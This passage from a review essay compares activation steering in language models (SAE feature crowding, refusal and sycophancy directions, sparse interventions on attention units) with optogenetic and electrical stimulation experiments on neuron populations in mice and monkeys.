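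A mean-difference vector for refusal would be a better reference because it doesn't depend on which features the researcher selected. Before steering, a researcher could compare a feature's neighbours with that vector and prefer features whose neighbours point in a similar direction to it. Liu and colleagues similarly compared features with a linear probe for sentiment on Gemma 2 2B. The features closest to the probe's direction were mostly near the top of the usual rankings, and similarity fell roughly exponentially with rank.

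The explanation is untested, because no one has measured both the push required and the side effects for the same features. The strongest evidence that crowding increases side effects comes from GPT-2, which Khan and colleagues didn't test. The two studies also define crowding differently. Duan uses absolute cosines, so a neighbour in the opposite direction counts as close, whereas Khan and colleagues look for the highest positive cosines. The difference matters for the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found, since amplifying one feature in a pair pushes the activation away from the other.

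The fairest comparison would measure side effects both at one fixed strength and at the strength where each feature first reaches the target. Khan and colleagues plan to do both. In the invented example, the two crowded features seem to harm unrelated neighbours equally per unit of push, but the one with helpful neighbours does much less damage by the time it reaches the target.

Steering may depend on which features fire together as well as on which directions are close. Khan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between firing together and the push required, but most of their Gemma 2 9B features never fired on the prompts they used to measure firing together. In Duan's Llama experiments, firing together predicted stability somewhat better than geometry did (0.207 against 0.148), after adjusting for the size of the effect and similar factors.

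Crowding also depends partly on the dictionary. At the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour was 0.392 in the smaller dictionary and 0.547 in one four times as large. Crowding is therefore a poor measure of superposition, which is a property of the model and doesn't change when a researcher trains a larger SAE. Crowding also provides little evidence about averaging, since neither study steered with mean-difference vectors, and overlap between features had almost no effect on averaging in Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic test.

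A researcher who can't find a feature for a rare concept, such as a little-known landmark, may need a larger dictionary, but any feature for it there will probably have closer neighbours. If those neighbours are for other landmarks in the same city, steering strongly enough to bring up the right one may bring up the others too.

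## What stimulating neurons in brains shows

Long before anyone steered a language model, neuroscientists were steering brains by stimulating chosen neurons. They record what the animal does or how its other neurons respond. Many of these experiments are about population coding, the way groups of neurons jointly represent something. A group may represent a quantity, such as the direction of a moving object, through many neurons that each contribute a little or a few that contribute a lot.

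### Many weak neurons or a few strong ones

Suppose that the rest of the brain reads a quantity $q$ from the firing rates $r_i$ of a group of neurons as a weighted sum:

$$q = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

In a distributed code, 100 neurons might each have a weight of 0.1, while in a sparse code, four neurons might each have a weight of 0.5. Both weight vectors have length 1.

Raising one neuron's rate by one unit raises $q$ by 0.1 in the distributed code and by 0.5 in the sparse one. But raising ten of the 100 neurons in the distributed code by one unit each raises $q$ by 1.0, twice as much as raising one neuron in the sparse code. So a researcher who changes an animal's behaviour by stimulating a few neurons hasn't shown that the brain normally uses only a few.

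The ten-neuron push also changes the activity in ways unrelated to $q$, though. Its total length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, but its component along the direction that carries $q$ is only 1.0 long. The perpendicular component, which is unrelated to $q$, is 3.0 long. Clamping one of the many SAE features that make up a broad concept has the same problem.

### Electrodes work where similar cells are neighbours

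The classic experiments used electrodes, which can't select individual cells. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots while a weak current stimulated a patch of visual cortex. Neighbouring cells there prefer similar directions of motion, and the current biased the monkeys' judgements towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred. In 2006, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky stimulated clusters of face-selective cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area, and monkeys became more likely to classify noisy images as faces.

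*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to choose where to stimulate the same area. The network's units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, and training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. The researchers matched the sheet to electrode recordings from two macaques, then searched it for the electrodes and images where stimulation should have the largest effect. The monkeys chose which of two pictures an image resembled more. The predicted shifts in their choices correlated at 0.53 with the actual shifts, although the network tended to overestimate them. In a second experiment, stimulation moved one monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the other monkey's electrode signal had become too poor to repeat the test.

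Mehrer and colleagues assume that the extra activity $\Delta r$ falls off exponentially with distance $d$ from the electrode:

$$\Delta r(d) = \Delta r(0)\, e^{-d/\lambda}$$

A stronger current increases $\lambda$, so it reaches more cells. Whether that helps depends on whether those cells favour the same answer. Suppose the current strongly affects 1,000 cells, each of which favours one of two answers by one unit. If they all favour the same answer, their effects add up to 1,000 units. If each cell's preference is random, the typical surplus for one answer is only about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ units, although the current disturbs just as many cells.

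The visual cortex of mice is much closer to the random case. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, a 2022 review of optical methods, describes its arrangement as "salt and pepper", with differently tuned cells mixed together. To stimulate cells that share a preference, researchers have to select them individually. They make the neurons sensitive to light, use a hologram to split a laser beam into many spots, and aim each spot at a chosen cell. A fluorescent protein shows how active the stimulated cells and their neighbours are.

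### How few neurons a mouse can notice

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used this technique to find the smallest amount of activity that a mouse can detect in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They first trained mice to lick for a reward whenever a diffuse light activated the area, then gradually dimmed the light and switched to stimulating 200 individually targeted neurons. The mice licked on 88% of these trials, compared with 11% of trials without stimulation.

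The researchers then stimulated subsets of 5 to 100 of the 200 neurons. Because the laser failed to activate many of its targets, they counted only the neurons that responded. Detection rose steeply with that number, going 10% of the way from its lowest to its highest level at about 14 neurons, halfway at about 22, and 90% of the way at about 37. At about 14 neurons, then, mice are just beginning to detect the stimulation and still miss it on most trials.

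Dalgleish and colleagues consider this support for sparse coding, the hypothesis that small subsets of neurons underlie perception. But they chose the neurons because they were sensitive to light, not because they shared a preference, and the mice had spent many sessions learning to detect artificial activity. Detection improved with practice, from 17% to 28% of trials between two sessions, and it improved about as much when the researchers switched to different neurons, so the mice seem to have learned to notice unusual activity in general. The experiment shows that the brain can detect a very small signal, but not that it normally represents a touch with 14 cells.

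### Noticing a push and perceiving something

Detecting stimulation is easier than perceiving something in particular. A mouse in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment could get its reward whether it felt a touch on a whisker, a flash or something unlike any natural sensation. To show that stimulation produces a particular perception, researchers need a task in which different stimulation patterns require different responses.

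Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used such a task. Mice saw vertical or horizontal moving stripes and had to respond to only one of the two orientations. The researchers identified neurons in the visual cortex that preferred each orientation, then stimulated one group or the other with no stripes on the screen. The mice gave the correct response for the orientation those neurons preferred. Noticing the laser would not have been enough to choose the correct response, since the mice could have noticed it whichever group was stimulated.

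However, the mice had been trained to tell the two kinds of stimulation apart, so they might have learned an arbitrary rule instead of seeing stripes. The response of the surrounding neurons makes this less likely. In mice not trained on the task, stimulating about 30 similarly tuned neurons activated others that were more likely to share their preference than to prefer the opposite orientation. The researchers excluded cells close to the stimulated ones, so stray light doesn't explain this. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) found that a classifier trained only on responses to real stripes could also classify activity that came purely from stimulating similarly tuned cells.

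Karl Deisseroth, who led Marshel and colleagues' research, pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019) that if about 20 neurons can create a perception, random activity should make us hallucinate constantly. Part of the reason we don't may be that 20 similarly tuned cells rarely fire together by chance.

### Two well-chosen neurons

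*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports an effect from stimulating only two neurons in mice. The mice had to lick when they saw stripes moving in one direction (the "Go" stimulus) and not when they saw stripes at a right angle to it. The Go stimulus activated a fairly consistent group (an "ensemble") of about 14 of the recorded neurons. The researchers used a statistical model to find the members whose activity best predicted the rest, expecting that stimulating these cells would activate the whole group.

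Performance in the table is the percentage of correct licks minus the percentage of wrong ones. The counts at low contrast come from trials in which the mouse licked correctly.

| Go stimulus | Stimulated neurons | Go neurons active | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal contrast | None | 6.3 | 81.5% |
| Normal contrast | 6–13 from outside the ensemble | 1.3 | 66.8% |
| Low contrast | None | 4.2 | 58.3% |
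| Low contrast | Two predictive members | 9.7 | 82.6% |

Stimulating other members of the ensemble hardly changed the number of active Go neurons (4.7), so the effect depended heavily on which cells were stimulated. Stimulating cells outside the ensemble made the mice worse at the task, which suggests that the laser doesn't simply encourage licking.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that such ensembles can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. The evidence that they are necessary is weak. Stimulating cells outside the ensemble reduced its appearance from 88% of Go trials to 4%, but performance fell by only about 15 points. The mice must have been using other neurons too, probably many that the microscope didn't record.

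The evidence that the ensemble is sufficient is also limited. With a blank screen, stimulating two neurons activated the whole ensemble on only about 5% of trials. Performance was 70.8% on those trials and 18.3% on trials where only part of the ensemble responded. If all the other trials had partial responses, average performance would be about 21%. The mouse could also have been more alert or already preparing to lick on the trials where the whole ensemble responded. Dalgleish and colleagues found that 46% of their neurons changed their activity with spontaneous licking, although Carrillo-Reid and colleagues showed that the Go ensemble normally becomes active well before the lick.

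*Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* (2022) contrasts this approach with choosing 10 to 30 neurons by their average activity during the relevant trials. The two approaches are a bit like steering a language model with sparse features and with dense directions. Averaging finds a group of units that respond to the concept, while Carrillo-Reid and colleagues looked for the few that influence the rest. Arad and colleagues similarly found that an SAE feature that responds to a concept may do nothing to produce it.

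### The surrounding network pushes back

Neurons also react when researchers stimulate their neighbours. In Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment, the more neurons the laser activated, the more surrounding neurons became less active than usual. The ratio of activated to suppressed neurons across the whole recorded area stayed close to its normal level (1.30 with stimulation and 1.24 without). The number of stimulated neurons accounted for about 66% of the variation in the mice's detection on held-out data, while the amount of suppression in the surrounding network predicted almost none of it.

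This reaction can be specific to what the neurons represent. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025) played tones of 16 and 54 kilohertz to a mouse while stimulating five cells in its auditory cortex that responded strongly to one of the two tones. Other cells that preferred the same tone then responded less to it, while cells that preferred the other tone were unaffected. Total activity didn't change measurably.

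Cells also respond less to a tone when it is repeated, so Kang and colleagues ran the procedure again with the laser power set to zero as a control. The drop among similarly tuned cells was larger with real stimulation than without it, and it persisted in the next recording session, after stimulation had ended. The affected cells were scattered among the others, so the interaction depends on what cells respond to, not only on where they are.

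Kang and colleagues found that stimulation quieted similarly tuned cells, which seems to conflict with Marshel and colleagues' finding that it activated them. The number of stimulated neurons may explain part of the difference. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) found that stimulating similarly tuned cells in the visual cortex can have opposite effects on the network, depending on the number of cells. Kang and colleagues stimulated five cells, and Marshel and colleagues stimulated about 30. But Carrillo-Reid and colleagues activated an ensemble by stimulating only two cells, so the choice of cells and what else the animal is seeing or hearing must also matter.

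A language model has no direct equivalent of this reaction within a layer. When a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at one token, the other activations at that layer and token don't readjust, because computation runs only forwards. Later layers can still counteract the change. In the experiment on switching from English to Mandarin, small rotations in most directions had little effect by the end of the network. A steering vector that barely works may therefore represent the concept well but be too weak to overcome what later layers do.

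### Following the population's own patterns

Neurons in a group don't vary independently, so their joint activity usually stays close to a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. In *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, Shenoy and Kao (2021) distinguish stimulation that keeps activity within the manifold from stimulation that creates patterns the circuit wouldn't normally produce. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argued that stimulation is a better test of what activity means if it follows the population's own patterns.

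Ordinary stimulation generally doesn't keep neural activity within its manifold, the set of patterns it normally follows. Shenoy and Kao explain that doing so usually requires exciting some neurons and inhibiting others, with millisecond precision. This is much easier in a language model, where subtracting is as simple as adding. Mean-difference vectors do both, and about half of the active features in Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility vector had negative weights.

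In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues tested whether monkeys can learn to produce unnatural patterns of neural activity. The monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of recorded neurons, and the researchers then changed how that activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys adapted much more easily when the new mapping required patterns within the existing manifold than when it required patterns outside it. This shows that the brain has difficulty generating unnatural patterns within a short time, but it doesn't show that such patterns have no effect when a researcher imposes them.

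A manifold also leaves out the order in which patterns normally occur. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, propose distinguishing pushes that fit the network's usual course over time from those that don't. They discuss an experiment in which researchers used light to make single neurons fire. Identifying which neuron had fired from the surrounding network's activity was much easier when the researchers triggered it than when it fired naturally. An artificial push can therefore leave a very clear trace because it is unusual, and a steering vector that has a large effect on later activations may do so for the same reason.

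### A push that lasts and a push that fades

How long a push lasts depends on the network's dynamics. Shenoy and Kao describe the simplest model, in which the state of the population at the next moment depends on its present state and on outside input:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe their effects. If $A$ multiplies activity along some direction by $\mu$ at each step, a push of size 1 in that direction shrinks to $\mu^t$ after $t$ steps.

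Suppose each step lasts one second and a researcher gives three pushes of size 1, 20 seconds apart. Along a direction with $\mu = 0.99$, about 82% of a push remains after 20 seconds, so the activity 20 seconds after the third push is about $0.82 + 0.67 + 0.55 = 2.04$. Along a direction with $\mu = 0.8$, only about 1% of a push remains after 20 seconds, and the total is about 0.01. If $\mu$ is 1 along one direction and smaller along all the others, the network has a line attractor, which is a line of states where activity can stay.

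*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found something close to this in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. Mice with their heads held in place watched another mouse attack an intruder. The researchers fitted a more flexible version of the model above to the recorded activity and found one slow and one fast dimension. They then removed the other mice, chose the five neurons that contributed most to one of the dimensions, and stimulated them with two-second pulses.

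Stimulating five neurons from the slow dimension made activity build up from one pulse to the next, and it didn't return to its starting level during the 20 seconds between pulses. Activity stopped rising after the third pulse. Stimulating five neurons from the fast dimension produced only a brief response to each pulse. Stimulating random neurons from neither set didn't move activity along either dimension.

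In a further test, Vinograd and colleagues first moved the lasting state by stimulating slow neurons and then stimulated fast ones. After a brief response, activity returned to the level set by the slow-neuron stimulation. The slow neurons also tended to activate each other, so stimulating five of them spread activity to others. The build-up appeared even in slow neurons more than 50 micrometres from all five targets.

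Earlier work found that the line attractor involves around 20–25% of the cells of this type in the region, yet stimulating five well-chosen cells could move it. A state can therefore involve many cells and still respond when only a few are stimulated, if the network spreads the effect. That may be why a single sycophancy feature could steer Claude even though sycophancy is a broad disposition, but nobody has shown that later layers spread the feature's effect in this way.

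The experiment shows less about behaviour, since the stimulated mice did nothing visibly different, perhaps because they were alone and couldn't move their heads. Vinograd and colleagues call the fast push "off-manifold" because it moves activity away from the attractor, but the fast neurons respond naturally when an intruder arrives. The experiment therefore compares two natural directions with different dynamics, rather than a natural pattern with an unnatural one.

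Language models keep a state differently from brains. Adding a vector doesn't change the weights, but after a researcher stops adding it, the text already written and its stored activations still influence later tokens. A brief push can therefore have a lasting effect without anything like a line attractor. Xie's fading push on maths problems worked largely by changing the first word of the answer. There is also evidence that steering need not always follow natural patterns. Following a curved path helped with days of the week, but Shih and colleagues' most effective vectors were far longer than any natural change.

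### Location matters in brains but not in models

Clustering matters for electrodes because current spreads to neighbouring cells. In a language model, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a researcher could shuffle the units and their weights together without changing any output. A vector can also push any combination of units by any amounts. Whether similar units are next to each other therefore doesn't affect which concepts researchers can steer. The nearest equivalent to spreading current is crowding, where a push along one direction also moves activity along similar directions.

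Another difference is that Dalgleish and colleagues chose fairly arbitrary neurons and trained the mice to recognise when those neurons were stimulated. A language model's weights stay fixed during steering, so the researcher has to find a change to the activations that the model already responds to. The 14 neurons in mice are therefore a poor guide to how many units steering should need.

In both cases, however, detecting a push should be distinguished from what the push conveys. A push can change a model's output a lot without making it express the intended concept, as may have happened with Khan and colleagues' refusal features. Pushing random units as a control, as Vinograd and colleagues did with neurons, helps to tell the two apart.

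### Sixty-four units in a language model

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues measured how many units steering needs. Their units, which they call neurons, are the individual numbers that attention heads output before the model projects them to the residual stream. They used 12 tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital or picking out the fruit from a list of words.

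The researchers first measured how much each unit's average activation differed between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. They multiplied each difference by a gradient that estimates how much the unit affects the correct answer, and kept the units with the largest expected effects. They then repeatedly adjusted which units to include and how strongly to push each one, so that the model gave the correct answer more often.

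The table gives the average accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples. A function vector is a dense vector that represents a task. The answer appears in the prompt in extractive tasks but not in abstractive ones.

| Model and tasks | No steering | Function vector, best layer | 64 units, not refined | 64 units, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 2% | 57% | 66% | 89% |
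| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 28% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 4% | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 3% | 43% | 65% | 98% |

The 64 units are less than 0.1% of those available, and 4 to 32 were enough on many tasks. The refinement accounts for much of the advantage. Some units that were expected to help a lot made the correct answer less likely, and the best strength for one unit could depend on how strongly the researchers pushed another. The comparison also favours the sparse method, because the researchers fitted that method to the correct answers for each task, while a function vector is an average of attention outputs.

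Few units doesn't mean a sparse change to the residual stream. If $S$ is the set of chosen units in one layer, $\delta_j$ the push on unit $j$, and $o_j$ the vector through which the unit writes to the residual stream, the intervention adds

$$\sum_{j \in S} \delta_j\, o_j$$

In Llama and Qwen, this is a constant vector, generally with non-zero values in all of the stream's dimensions. (Gemma 3 normalises the attention output first, so the sum isn't exact there.) Ernst and colleagues found that a single layer was enough with 64 or more units. In that case, their sparse intervention also steers along a dense direction, but one they built from a small number of parts. With fewer units, spreading them over several layers worked much better, and a vector at one layer can't exactly reproduce the effect.

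They also tested their method on AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2. With 64 units, it did about as well as the dense steering baselines. Larger sets did better, but about 1,000 units did as well as a set as large as the residual stream's full dimension. That is roughly half the dimension in the 2B model and under a third in the 9B model. So open-ended writing about a concept seems to benefit from more units than a one-word answer does, but the study doesn't compare broad and narrow concepts.

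Concepts with related meanings tended to share units. For the 9B model, Ernst and colleagues took sets of 256 units for 150 concepts that steered well, and grouped the concepts by how much their sets overlapped. Most of the groups made sense, such as those about science or personal struggles.

But 81 units each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, and on average they made up at least a quarter of each set. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these units help the model to express concepts in general. They could also reflect the difference in style between AxBench's positive texts, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and its negative ones, which Gemma wrote. Rebuilding the sets with positive texts from Gemma would show whether the 81 units remain.

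### What a neuron contributes at one time

Ernst and colleagues steered well with small sets of units, so superposition may be less of an obstacle to steering with a few individual neurons than it appears. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things might be expected to bring up all of them when it is activated. They also cite research showing that individual neurons can describe some computations about as sparsely as the SAEs previously used to analyse them. One possible explanation is that a neuron takes part in several concepts across different texts but usually contributes to only one at a time.

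Even if that is right, steering could bring out the wrong concept. Normally, the rest of the activation pattern may determine which of a neuron's meanings applies. If a neuron contributes to one concept in legal texts and another in recipes, adding the same amount to its activation everywhere could bring out either concept, depending on the prompt. Steering with several neurons that share only the intended concept should reduce this ambiguity. Researchers could test this by comparing how often an unrelated concept appears when they steer with one neuron and when they steer with a small group at equal total strength.
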